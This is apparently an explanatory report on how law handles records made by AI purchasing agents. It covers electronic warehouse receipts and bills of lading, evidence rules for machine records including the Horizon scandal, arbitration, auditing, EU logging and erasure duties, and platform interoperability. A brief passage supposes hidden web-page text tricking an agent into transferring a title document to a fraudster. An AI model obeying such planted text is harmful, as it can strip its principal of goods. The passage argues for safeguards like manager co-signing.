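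Slaw's *Reliable Electronic Transferable Records* (2017) concluded of the Model Law that "it all boils down to reliability". The law firm Weightmans suggests that the reliability requirement may create uncertainty under the UK Act. Kennedys' *The Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023* reports that the Law Commission expects courts to fill in much of the detail. Until they do, Bank A can protect itself by asking for the register's audit reports before it lends.

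Converting a receipt between paper and electronic form can also make a double pledge possible again. Under the UK Act, a paper receipt ceases to have effect when its electronic replacement includes a statement of the conversion. DSIT warns that if the parties forget the statement, the electronic version may count as a new document while the paper one remains valid. The supplier could then pledge one to each bank.

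### The cargo convention

Documents for road, rail and air transport generally lack a bill of lading's power to transfer rights to the goods. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents* (2025) would create a document of title for international transport of any kind, on paper or in electronic form. A transport operator would issue one only by agreement with the sender. Transferring the document would have the same effect on rights to the goods as handing over the goods, and the holder would have to surrender the document to collect them. For electronic versions, the convention largely repeats the Model Law's requirements of a reliable method and exclusive control.

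The convention keeps an old weakness of paper documents. An operator can issue several originals, and surrendering any one of them is enough to collect the goods. The document is supposed to state how many originals exist, so a careful bank will ask for all of them.

China, Ghana and 24 other countries signed the convention in Accra on 26 October 2026, according to China Daily's *China, 25 other countries sign UN convention on negotiable cargo documents* (2026). Signing doesn't bind a country, as allAfrica's *Rwanda, 25 Other Countries Sign UN Convention On Cargo Trade* (2026) points out. The convention takes effect 180 days after ten states ratify or otherwise formally join it, according to the *NCD Convention Tracker* from ESCAP, the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific. Even if ten had joined on the day of the ceremony, it would not have applied before late April 2027.

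The extent of national legislation is easier to exaggerate. *ICC launches tracker to map digital cargo document treaty progress* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that 62.5% of global exports come from economies that have adopted the 2017 Model Law, aligned their laws with it or committed to do so, up from 34.3% in October 2023. The figure comes from an International Chamber of Commerce initiative that campaigns for such laws. Because it measures exports and includes commitments, a promise from one large exporter could raise it by several points, and it doesn't show how many countries have legislated. Those that have, such as Singapore and the UK, are still a small minority.

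Supporters of legislation also tend to give it too much credit. *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2025) lists among the benefits of reform that worldwide use of electronic bills of lading doubled in the year after the UK Act took effect. But the nine large carriers had promised to switch seven months before the Act took effect, and their promise probably explains some of the increase.

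### When an agent holds the key

Suppose the supplier repays Bank A, gets the receipt back and transfers it to a key that the retailer's agent uses. Neither the key nor the agent can be the holder, because the holder must be someone who can legally possess things. The American tests expressly let a person identify itself by a cryptographic key. UNCITRAL would accept a pseudonym if the parties can link it to a real name when necessary. So the retailer can have control of the receipt through the agent's key, as long as it can prove that the key is its own.

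Intention also matters under English law. If the agent accepted the receipt at 3 a.m., perhaps nobody at the retailer knew it existed. DSIT expects courts to consider the available evidence of a person's state of mind, which in this case might be only the agent's log. A signed instruction allowing the agent to receive and hold warehouse receipts for the retailer would be better evidence. AP2's mandates don't serve this purpose because they cover purchases and payments.

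The Commonwealth's model law covers both automated systems and transferable records, and repeats UNCITRAL's rules on attribution and on actions that no human reviewed. If the retailer's agent later transfers the receipt to a bank under a loan agreement, these rules should make the transfer the retailer's act. They don't directly determine who possesses a document that the agent is merely holding.

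The software vendor that runs the agent may be able to use the key too. The result depends on who can act without whom.

| Who can move the receipt | American sharing rule | UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer or the vendor, each acting alone | The retailer's power still counts as exclusive | The document can qualify if the two can't exercise control at the same time |
| Only the two together | The retailer's power still counts as exclusive, unless the vendor transferred the receipt to it | The law treats them as one person |
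| The vendor alone, while the retailer needs the vendor | The retailer's power is not exclusive | The document can qualify, but possession depends on factual control and intention |

In the last case, the retailer can still have control under American law if the vendor acknowledges that it holds the receipt on the retailer's behalf. The vendor doesn't have to acknowledge this, and doing so normally creates no duty to the retailer. The retailer therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to acknowledge the arrangement and follow the retailer's instructions. Under UNCITRAL's approach, using a service provider doesn't destroy exclusive control, but national law determines whether the retailer or the provider is the person in control.

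A vendor's access to the key can be dangerous even if it complies with all of these laws. The UK Act, for example, doesn't exclude a system merely because its administrator can move users' documents. The tests establish whether the record can work like paper, and a dishonest custodian can misuse a paper receipt too.

A hijacked agent can also do more harm with a document of title than with a spending mandate, which has a limit. Suppose hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into transferring the receipt to a fraudster, who sells it to an innocent trader. In the United States, someone who buys a negotiable document of title in good faith, for value and in the regular course of business can be entitled to the goods even if the seller obtained the document by fraud or theft. The retailer would then lose sensors it had paid for. It could reduce the risk by requiring a manager to co-sign any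 transfer, which the tests allow.

Programs can also move a receipt without any agent making a choice. Under the American rules, Bank A can have exclusive power even if software will automatically return the receipt to the supplier when the supplier repays the loan. Similarly, DSIT considers a lender to be using a pledged document even if the lender's system prevents it from transferring the document until the borrower repays or defaults, because the lender can still stop anyone else from dealing with it.

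### Tying the record to the sensors

A register can show that Bank A is entitled to the sensors described in the receipt without showing that they are in the warehouse. Suppose a warehouse robot scans the labels on 40 cartons, each supposed to contain 50 sensors, and reports the arrival of 2,000. The robot's signed report is authentic and its carton count is correct, so the warehouse issues the receipt. If 20 of the cartons contain bricks, the stock is worth $25,000, or $15,000 less than Bank A lent.

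The law makes the company that issues a document of title answer for its description of the goods. An American warehouse is generally liable for a wrong description to a lender that relied on the receipt in good faith, unless the receipt conspicuously and truthfully states that the warehouse doesn't know what the cartons contain. The cargo convention has a similar rule for transport. Once an innocent third party has relied on the document, the transport operator can't defeat that party's claim with evidence that the description was wrong. The operator can avoid this by disclaiming the sender's information on the face of the document, but only if it has reason to think the information is false or has no reasonable means of checking it.

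Robots and sensors could make that exception harder to use. An operator whose robot weighs every carton can hardly argue that it had no reasonable means of checking the weight, though it might still be unable to check what a sealed carton contains. Machine reports are therefore most valuable to a bank when a solvent company has relied on them to issue a document for which it is liable.

A token that only describes the sensors provides less protection. Article 12 can free a good-faith buyer from rival claims to the token itself, but generally not from rival claims to the goods it describes. Bank A could have full control of the token while another lender collected the sensors.

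Tracking data may help detect problems. UNCITRAL's commentary allows an electronic record to include changing information, such as a ship's position, if national law permits it, and Castellani recommends recording every event in the record's life. But a location tag shows only where the tag is, so if someone moves it to another truck, the record will track the wrong cargo.

The final handover also has to match the record. If the register cancels the receipt before the retailer's truck is loaded, the retailer briefly has neither the receipt nor the sensors. If the warehouse releases the sensors first, the retailer could pledge the receipt after the sensors have left the warehouse. To avoid both problems, the register could freeze the receipt when the retailer presents it, blocking any transfer, and cancel it once the warehouse and the retailer have both signed for the same number of cartons.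 If the warehouse's robot counts 40 and the retailer's truck counts 38, the receipt would stay frozen until someone checked the truck.

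## How courts, arbitrators and auditors use machine records

Suppose the price of sensors falls before delivery, the retailer refuses to pay, and the supplier sues for $50,000. The supplier has the order signed with the agent's key, a server log showing that the order arrived at 8:57, the two agents' messages, and a warehouse inspector's report that all 2,000 sensors worked. The court has to decide whether each record is authentic, meaning that it is what the supplier claims, and whether the rules of evidence allow it to be considered. The court then decides how much weight to give the records it admits.

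### Authenticity in American courts

In federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the supplier to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the order is genuine. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). A $50,000 contract claim would usually go to a state court, because federal courts generally hear such disputes only above $75,000. Most states, however, model their evidence rules on the federal ones.

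The agent's signature and a certificate tying its key to the retailer would normally meet the standard. Circumstantial evidence can also meet it. In a 2016 case, *United States v. Browne*, prosecutors had to connect the defendant to Facebook chats sent under the name "Billy Button". They relied on his statement that the account was his, victims who had met him in person, and a phone found at his home. Similarly, the supplier could show that the retailer had paid for earlier orders signed with the same key.

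Proving authenticity used to require a witness even when nobody seriously doubted the record. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* (2016) describes the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning, where the prosecution wanted to use an archived copy of a WikiLeaks page. The judge required the archive's records custodian to travel from San Francisco to Maryland to vouch for it.

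Since December 2017, two US Federal Rules of Evidence have let a written certificate replace the witness who would otherwise authenticate an electronic record. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as a server log. A qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results and that the printout reflects what the system recorded. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic files. A technician computes the hash of the original file and of the copy, and certifies that the hashes match. The party offering the record must give the other party reasonable notice and let it inspect the record and the certificate. If the other party doesn't object in time, the party offering the record needs no witness to authenticate it.

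A court can reject a certificate because of its wording. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines 19 federal opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026 on a related rule, which lets a party authenticate a record by showing that the system behind it is accurate. In one, a Mississippi court rejected certificates for tracking data from a UPS truck because they did not address the accuracy of the process. The essay argues that such rulings confuse authenticity with reliability, and that reliability should be a separate, stricter test. Until the rule changes, the supplier's engineer should explain in the certificate how the server records the time of an order and state that the process is accurate.

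The engineer also can't use the certificate to interpret the record. The engineer may certify that the log shows an order at 8:57, but not that the retailer therefore accepted the supplier's terms.

The retailer might claim that the supplier forged the order with AI. Under existing law, the possibility of tampering is not enough to exclude a record from evidence. Furman's committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) under which the retailer would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the order. The supplier would then have to prove that the order was more likely than not authentic. The committee hasn't proposed adopting the draft, partly because only 15 respondents to a survey of federal judges said they had dealt with deepfakes.

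Wang, Cerrone and Sevier of Florida State University identify a weakness in the rules, which assume that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). A digital signature reduces that problem for the sensor order because an expert can test the signature by calculation, however convincing a forged document looks. The agents' unsigned messages lack this protection.

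### Hearsay and business records

Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the courtroom, offered to prove that it is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a statement, so data that a machine produces on its own is usually not hearsay.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a Ninth Circuit immigration case, a border agent had recorded the coordinates of an arrest on a GPS device. Google Earth placed a labelled marker at those coordinates on a satellite image. The court held that the marker was not hearsay because a program, not a person, had positioned and labelled it. It treated malfunction or tampering as a question of authenticity, which the defendant had not raised at trial.

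Most of the supplier's file would pass this test, but a machine record can have human statements inside it.

| Record | Is it hearsay? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Server log showing the order at 8:57 | No | Software wrote the time without human help |
| The agent's signed order | No | The order is itself the act of agreeing, not a report of some other event |
| Supplier's email stating that the retailer's manager confirmed the price by phone | Yes, if offered to prove the call | A person made the statement |
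| Inspector's report that all the sensors worked | Yes, but probably admissible | It should fall within the business records exception |
| AI summary of a conversation with the manager | Unsettled | Software wrote it, but it repeats what a person said |

The business records exception, Rule 803(6), admits a record made at or near the time of the event by someone with knowledge, or from information that person supplied. According to Open Casebook's *803(6) and 902(10)*, the business must also have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and must make such records routinely. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or preparation was untrustworthy. The inspector's report fits the exception if the warehouse inspects every delivery, but a report the supplier ordered after the retailer refused to pay would be much harder to fit.

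Storing a message does not make its contents a business record. In *Browne*, the court accepted that Facebook's records could show which accounts had exchanged messages and when. It did not accept the contents as Facebook's business records, because Facebook neither checked them nor relied on them. An operator's log of the agents' negotiation may have the same limit. The supplier can often avoid the issue with a Rule 902(13) certificate, which doesn't have to meet the business records conditions, as Joseph notes in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence*. The certificate proves only authenticity, so the retailer can still raise any hearsay objection to what people wrote.

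The AI summary is the hardest item. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't cover AI output, because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would extend the rule to AI statements. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, testimony that no current rule squarely prevents.

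Bellin's proposal would suit disputes over agents better than its critics' objection about cross-examination implies. Many hearsay exceptions already admit statements by people who never appear in court, because the circumstances make the statements fairly reliable. Under such a rule, a court could exclude an agent's note that "the manager approved the price" when the agent's own operator offers it, but still admit a routine delivery entry. Statements by the retailer's agent could probably still be used against the retailer, because a party generally can't use the hearsay rule to exclude its own statements.

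### Proposed Rule 707

The committee published its own proposal, Rule 707, for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply to machine output that is offered without an expert but would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. For example, after 300 sensors fail, the supplier might offer an AI analysis concluding that the retailer's staff damaged them. Under Rule 702, a human engineer who reached that conclusion would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. Rule 707 would apply the same requirement to the AI analysis if the supplier submitted it without an expert.

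Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some thought the rule was premature, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only AI, require notice, and require an expert in all but exceptional cases. It then decided to study the draft further instead of publishing it again. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes a symposium scheduled for October to consider whether the two AI drafts were needed.

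According to the *Texas Law Review* essay, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2029. It may never do so. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The delay matters little for the sensor order, since a log entry recording an order is not an expert opinion. It matters more if companies start asking an AI to explain why their agents bought something.

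Admitting the logs as evidence does not settle the dispute either. If the supplier's log records the order at 8:57 and the retailer's log records it at 9:04, both logs are probably authentic and neither is hearsay, so the jury would see both and have to decide which time is right.

### Horizon and the English presumption

In English civil cases, disputes about machine records are mostly about how much weight the records should carry. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 stops courts from excluding evidence merely because it is hearsay, and the civil procedure rules treat a party as accepting that a disclosed document is authentic unless the party gives notice that it wants proof. English courts also presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

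A 1984 statute required prosecutors to prove that the computer that produced a record had been operating properly. The Law Commission recommended repeal because the requirement was burdensome and did little to expose real errors. Parliament repealed it in 1999, leaving only the presumption that the computer was working properly.

That same year the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of these branches and had to repay any losses they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded the money or prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office.

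Lee Castleton's signature on computer-generated accounts counted against him in court. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 missing from a branch in Bridlington. Castleton blamed the Horizon accounting system, but because he had signed off the accounts it produced, the High Court held in 2007 that he had to prove them wrong. He had no lawyer, and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. He lost and had to pay £321,000 in costs.

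In 2019, after more than 500 sub-postmasters had sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had resisted disclosing Fujitsu's list of known errors. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute.

Some of the false entries involved no tampering. In 2015, staff at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded an £8,000 cash delivery. The screen froze, the user pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The branch's accounts then included £24,000 that had never arrived. A hash chain or a transparency log would have preserved all four entries, because nobody changed them afterwards.

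An agent could easily produce the same error. Suppose the retailer's agent sends its order, gets no reply, and sends it twice more. The supplier's log contains three signed orders totaling 6,000 sensors and $150,000. Every signature is valid and the log is complete, but the retailer wanted only 2,000 sensors. To show this, the retailer needs evidence of how the software behaved, such as error messages, the times of the retries and reports of the same fault from other customers. The vendor or the supplier may hold much of that evidence.

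English courts presume that a computer system worked properly. This puts a party without evidence about the system in a difficult position, since it has to point to a fault before the other side must prove that the system worked. The usual defence of the presumption is that courts would waste time if a party had to prove the reliability of every email server, and that most ordinary software works well enough. In 2020, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists proposed a middle course. The party relying on the system would first disclose its error logs, audit reports and records of software changes, and would have to prove reliability only if those revealed problems.

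In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested leaving out routine material such as text messages and photographs, which would focus any reform on systems like Horizon. The exercise concerned only prosecutions, so it would not help a retailer in Castleton's position today, sued by its supplier over an agent's order. The retailer's best protection is a contractual right to the supplier's error logs.

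### Presumptions in EU law

The European Union applies its legal presumptions to particular services, not to computers in general. Under the eIDAS Regulation, a 2014 law on electronic identification that the EU expanded in 2024, a trust service is "qualified" if its provider has passed an independent assessment and a national supervisor has granted the status.

| Qualified service | What the court presumes or accepts | What the other side can still dispute |
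|---|---|---|
| Signature, made by an individual | It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature | Whether the signer had authority |
| Seal, made by a company | The data is unaltered and came from that company | Whether the contents are true, or the company agreed to them |
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data is unaltered | Who created the data |
| Electronic ledger | The entries are unaltered and in the correct order | Whether the entries are true or any are missing |

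Only a human can make a qualified signature, so the retailer's agent cannot make one. The retailer could instead let the agent's software apply the retailer's qualified seal. If the retailer then denied sending the order, it would have to rebut the presumption with evidence, for instance that a thief had stolen the key. A qualified timestamp would give the supplier a similar advantage in the argument over 8:57 and 9:04, but like a root published on a blockchain, it would prove only that the order existed by that time.

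A court cannot reject a signature, seal, timestamp or ledger merely because it is electronic or unqualified. But if it is unqualified, the supplier has to prove what the regulation presumes for qualified ones, such as who held the key and how the log detects changes. Records on an ordinary public blockchain are unqualified, because at least one qualified provider must manage a qualified ledger. They may still be very convincing, but the supplier may have to pay an expert to explain them.

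None of these presumptions would have protected a sub-postmaster. A qualified seal on the Dalmellington accounts would have correctly established that they came from the Post Office and that nobody had changed them, but not that the figures were right.

### Arbitration

In arbitration, the parties choose a private decision-maker and agree to accept the result. They can also agree in advance on what counts as proof. For instance, the supplier and retailer could agree that

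- an order signed with a listed key counts as the retailer's unless it reported the key stolen first,
- a named timestamp service decides when an order arrived, and
- each side will hand over its agent's logs and error reports within ten days of a complaint.

The last clause would remove much of the disadvantage Castleton faced. Arbitrators under the American Arbitration Association's commercial rules don't have to follow the rules of evidence, so they could consider the AI summary and decide how much weight to give it.

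Arbitration can be quick, particularly when the arbitrator decides from documents. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction cases. A human arbitrator reviews its draft decisions. Awards are also easier to enforce abroad under the New York Convention of 1958, which generally requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign awards without rehearing the case. Courts may refuse only on limited grounds, such as an invalid agreement to arbitrate or a party that had no chance to present its case.

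The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* proposes organising agent disputes around identity, authority and the agreed terms. Arbitrators can establish these only from records such as mandates and hashed terms. McCormack has considered whether the association's arbitrators need training in new kinds of evidence. She told the association's podcast that she worries more about forged documents than fake video, because nearly all disputes depend on a document.

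Arbitration loses its speed advantage if the retailer denies that its agent agreed to arbitrate. American courts usually let the arbitrator decide challenges to the contract as a whole, but they decide themselves whether the parties ever made an agreement. If the supplier's arbitration clause was in terms that the retailer's agent never opened, the supplier may therefore spend a year in court before the arbitration starts. A mandate that expressly allows the agent to accept arbitration would help avoid this delay. An award binds only those who agreed to arbitrate, so a bank that has lent against the warehouse receipt can generally ignore it.

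Consumers have stronger reasons to object to arbitration. A shopper's agent could accept an arbitration clause that the shopper never saw, and in the United States such clauses often ban class actions. The Supreme Court largely upheld these bans in 2011. Suppose a seller's faulty agent overcharges 10,000 people by $30 each. Few of them would bring a case over $30, so the seller may keep most of the $300,000.

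Supporters reply that individual arbitration can be cheaper and easier than going to court. It can also be expensive for companies when many customers file at once. Amazon dropped its consumer arbitration clause in 2021 after facing more than 75,000 claims. But that depended on law firms recruiting claimants in bulk, and many companies have since rewritten their clauses to slow such filings.

European consumers have more protection. EU law treats a term as potentially unfair if it forces consumers into arbitration outside the ordinary legal system, and in the United Kingdom such a clause does not bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less. Arbitration is a good choice for business purchases such as the sensors. For consumers, it would be fairer to offer it only after a dispute arises, so they can decide then whether to accept.

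### What an auditor needs

An audit covers all the agent's purchases, so American auditing standards require auditors to test whether information a company produces is complete and accurate before they rely on it.

Suppose the retailer's log lists 209 purchases in a month and its bank statement shows 212 payments to suppliers. The auditor traces the payments back to the log and finds three purchases that the agent never recorded. The auditor also traces log entries to the bank statement to find any purchases that never happened. Neither check reveals orders that the agent placed but has not paid for, so the auditor asks suppliers what the retailer owes them.

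Receipts can show what the agent bought, but the auditor also has to judge whether the controls on the agent worked. To do that, the auditor needs to know the agent's circumstances at the time of each purchase.

| Record | What the auditor can test with it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the agent's behaviour changed after an update |
| Instructions and mandate in force | Whether the agent broke a rule or followed a bad one |
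| Offers and web pages the agent saw | Whether it ignored a cheaper offer or a hidden instruction misled it |
| Software checks and human approvals | Whether someone bypassed a control |
| Error reports and retries | Whether one intended order became several |

For example, suppose the average price the retailer pays for cable rises 6% in March. If the log shows that the vendor replaced the model on 3 March, the auditor can compare purchases before and after that date. Without a record of the model version, the auditor can't tell whether the increase came from a worse model or higher market prices.

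Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for keeping these records, because the vendor may have withdrawn the old model, supplier websites will have changed, and the same model can answer the same request differently. The proposed note to Rule 707 lists similar matters for courts to consider, including what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

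### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some of these records, but only for high-risk systems. Providers must design such systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the company that uses the system must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems whose use appears on the Act's high-risk list, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

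The list covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, but not ordinary purchasing. The Act therefore does not require logging for an agent that orders sensors, whatever it spends. If the retailer told the same agent to select freelance technicians to install the sensors, the system could become high-risk, because the list includes tools for choosing people for work. An agent that assesses a consumer's creditworthiness before offering payment in instalments could also be high-risk.

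Six months is too short for a commercial dispute, even for a high-risk system. A buyer or seller generally has four years to sue over a sale of goods under American law, and six years for breach of contract in England. The retailer should require its vendor to keep the order records for at least that long. American courts also require the retailer to preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. If it then lets the vendor's software delete the logs on schedule, a federal court can order measures to make up for the harm. If the retailer meant to destroy the logs, the court can also tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to it.

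### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Data protection law can instead require companies to delete records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may not keep personal data for longer than they need it, and people can often demand that it be erased. Even the sensor order contains personal data if the mandate names the purchasing manager. An agent that shops for consumers will record names, addresses and sometimes health information.

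The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs for legal claims or must keep by law. The retailer could therefore refuse to delete the manager's signed approval while the supplier might still sue. But the exceptions cover only what the company needs, so they would not justify indefinitely keeping every chat between a shopper and an agent in case one became useful.

Transparency logs and blockchains are designed to prevent anyone from removing entries, which makes deletion difficult. Storing only hashes gives limited protection. If the log contains the hash of "Maria Keller, 4 Lindenstrasse, Berlin", anyone with a list of Berlin residents can hash each name and address until one matches. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned that hashes of personal data can themselves be personal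 data. It also said that technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to comply.

A better method is to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. The company keeps the record and the random number in an ordinary database and publishes only the hash. While it has both, it can prove that the record is unaltered. To erase the record, it deletes both, which makes it practically impossible to guess the record from the published hash. Every other company with a copy must do the same, so the agent's operator, the shop and the payment company need matching deletion schedules.

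Encrypting the record and later destroying the key has a similar effect, and would suit a log such as Sello's, which stores encrypted receipts. But the encrypted text would stay public, and someone might have copied the key or might break the encryption decades later. The random-number method is safer because the log never contains the personal data, even in encrypted form.

Erasure still destroys evidence, whichever method a company uses. If Maria Keller has the record of her agent's order deleted and later complains that the goods were faulty, the shop may have only a hash that it can no longer match to anything. A shop can reduce the problem by storing personal details separately from order details from the start, so that the item, price and terms survive under an order number after it deletes her name and address. Maria could then prove her purchase with her own signed receipt, if her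 agent had kept it.

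## Making records work across platforms and countries

The sensor order has worked so far because every company's software could read and check the others' records. Now suppose the retailer, in England, gives its agent an AP2 mandate, but the supplier's software accepts only a format that its own trading platform invented. The warehouse is in Singapore, and the bank that may lend against the sensors is in a country with no law on electronic documents of title. Each record could be valid in the system that produced it and still be unreadable or have no legal effect elsewhere.

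### Format, meaning, keys and law

| Level | What the recipient needs | How the sensor records could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Software that can open and check the file | The supplier's system rejects the AP2 mandate |
| Meaning | The same understanding of the contents | The two companies count "delivery" from different events |
| Trust in keys | A reason to believe that the signing key belongs to the issuer | The bank does not recognise the authority that certified the warehouse's key |
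| Legal effect | A court that gives the record its intended force | The bank's own courts do not treat an electronic receipt as a right to the goods |

A format failure is at least obvious, because the software rejects the file, but signatures make it awkward to repair. In the toy example, the retailer signed the order with the quantity first, as 2000 25, which hashed to 9. If the supplier's system puts the price first, it hashes 25 2000, gets 18, and rejects a genuine signature. A converter could rewrite the AP2 mandate in the supplier's format, but the purchasing manager never signed the new version. The supplier would have to trust whoever runs the converter, so it should keep the signed original for an arbitrator to check.

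A mismatch in meaning is worse because the record still passes every check. Suppose the mandate requires delivery by 1 March. The retailer means that the sensors must reach the warehouse by then, but the supplier's system counts goods as delivered once the carrier collects them. Human traders avoid this problem by using published trade terms. Under "Ex Works", the seller has delivered once the goods are ready for collection at its own premises. Agents can cite the same terms if both companies' software defines them the same way.

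Keys trusted in one country are often not trusted in another. UNCITRAL (2025) surveyed states on their electronic commerce laws, and 20 of the 23 that replied recognised foreign electronic signatures, but only six applied the same rules to foreign and domestic electronic evidence. Ten set conditions on the authenticity, reliability or origin of foreign evidence, and four required an international agreement that recognised the foreign certificate or signature. The states that replied are probably more advanced than most.

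Under UNCITRAL's 2022 model law on identity and trust services, a foreign signature service would have the same effect as a domestic one if its reliability was "substantially equivalent". But UNCITRAL's *Preparatory work on enabling end-to-end trade digitalization and paperless trade* (2026) reports that countries lack common criteria for applying that test.

Legal effect is the hardest to predict. Singapore's law would probably help the bank while the sensors are in Singapore, but the supplier's creditors might sue in the bank's own country. Courts often decide which country's law governs a paper title document by where the paper is, but an electronic receipt has no obvious location. The Hague Conference on Private International Law is working on that question.

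Customs officers can cause the same problem as courts. *UK government weighs approach to trade digitalisation after major research project* (Basquill, 2026) reports that even when a bank accepts electronic bills from several platforms, customs in the destination country may not recognise the platform the parties used. *SME Capability and Digitalising Trade with Electronic Trade Documents* (McHugh and Savatherajan), based on 23 interviews for the same UK research programme, found that a single requirement for a paper document keeps the whole shipment on paper.

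### How shipping platforms exchange bills

The shipping industry has tackled all four levels for one document, the electronic bill of lading. Until recently, everyone involved in a shipment had to join the same platform. The DCSA, the container lines' standards body, designed a framework that lets a firm on one platform send a bill to a firm on another. Suppose the sensors travel by sea, the supplier uses the CargoX platform, and the bank uses WaveBL.

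1. CargoX sends the bill to WaveBL through the Platform Interoperability (PINT) standard, which gives both platforms a common way to exchange it.
2. The Control Tracking Registry, a shared record of which platform controls each bill, changes its entry from CargoX to WaveBL.
3. WaveBL's own records name the bank as the holder.
4. If the supplier tries to pledge the same bill through a third platform, that platform can see from the registry that WaveBL controls it, and should refuse.

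The registry does the job SeaDocs once did, but it needs to record only which platform controls a bill, not who owns the cargo. That should make it easier for competitors to accept.

The legal part is the Standard Annex, which each platform adds to its terms. The supplier and the bank have signed different rulebooks, but both rulebooks now contain the same rules for transfers between platforms. A separate agreement governs the platforms' duties to each other. According to DCSA (2026), the framework works even in countries that do not recognise electronic bills. This holds between the parties, who have agreed to treat the bill like paper, but like any rulebook, the annex does not bind outsiders, such as a bankrupt supplier's liquidator.

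The International Group of P&I Clubs, the mutual insurers that cover most ocean trade, also has to approve each platform's terms. Carriers want this approval because they could otherwise lose cover for losses that a paper bill would have prevented. The DCSA treats the approval as establishing the framework's "validity and security". It is strong evidence that specialists consider the system sound, but it only determines what the insurers will cover, and a court could still find a transfer invalid.

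DCSA (2025) announced the first live transfer under the framework on 15 May 2025. The South Korean carrier HMM sent a bill to Suzano, a Brazilian pulp producer, using CargoX and another platform, edoxOnline. ICC Academy's *Break the eBL silos* (2025) describes an earlier transfer between platforms in March 2025, when the carrier OOCL moved a bill from IQAX to CargoDocs under an agreement between the two platforms to share liability. Connecting every pair of platforms through such agreements would take ten agreements for five platforms and 66 for twelve, whereas under the DCSA's framework each platform adopts one set of rules.

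As of June 2026, five platforms had adopted the second version of the annex with the insurers' approval: CargoX, edoxOnline, TradeGo, WaveBL and eTEU. Suppose again that half of all firms have joined a platform, but that they are spread evenly and at random across five platforms. If the platforms are closed, a sale between three firms can use an electronic bill only when all three have joined the same one, which happens about one time in 200. Connecting the platforms raises this to one time in eight, the same as with a single platform, but does not help firms that have joined none.

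The market has more than a dozen platforms, most of them outside the network. IQAX was not among the five, although it had added earlier interoperability clauses to its terms. It works with the Global Shipping Business Network (GSBN), whose blockchain system has handled more than 550,000 electronic bills, according to India Seatrade News (2026). The DCSA's June announcement did not include the number of bills that had moved between platforms, so the framework's use is harder to document than its approval.

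### TradeTrust

With Singapore's TradeTrust, the supplier and the bank don't need to join the same service or accept any central terms. TradeTrust is free, open-source software backed by the government agency IMDA. The warehouse would issue its receipt as a file that any compatible program can open, and link the file to its own internet domain so that the bank can see who issued it. For a document that changes hands, a program on a public blockchain records the current holder.

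TradeTrust's lack of central terms is both its main attraction and its main legal weakness. Parties trading between Singapore and the UK can rely on those countries' statutes. The bank's country has no such statute, and TradeTrust provides no equivalent of the DCSA's annex, so the supplier and the bank would have to write their own agreement. The issuer's domain name also connects the receipt only to a website and does not prove that the company behind it owns a warehouse.

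*Rapid Evidence Review on the SME Capability and Digitalising Trade with ETDs* (Garnizova, Strong and Fisch, 2026) credits TradeTrust with more than 30 successful trials. Trials show that the software works, but they don't measure everyday use. ICC Academy's article presents TradeTrust as the most feasible and scalable solution, but IMDA paid for the article. The article is right that the DCSA's approach needs more coordination and a central registry, but that extra work also produces rules on who pays when a transfer goes wrong. TradeTrust users have to find such rules in general law or agree on their own.

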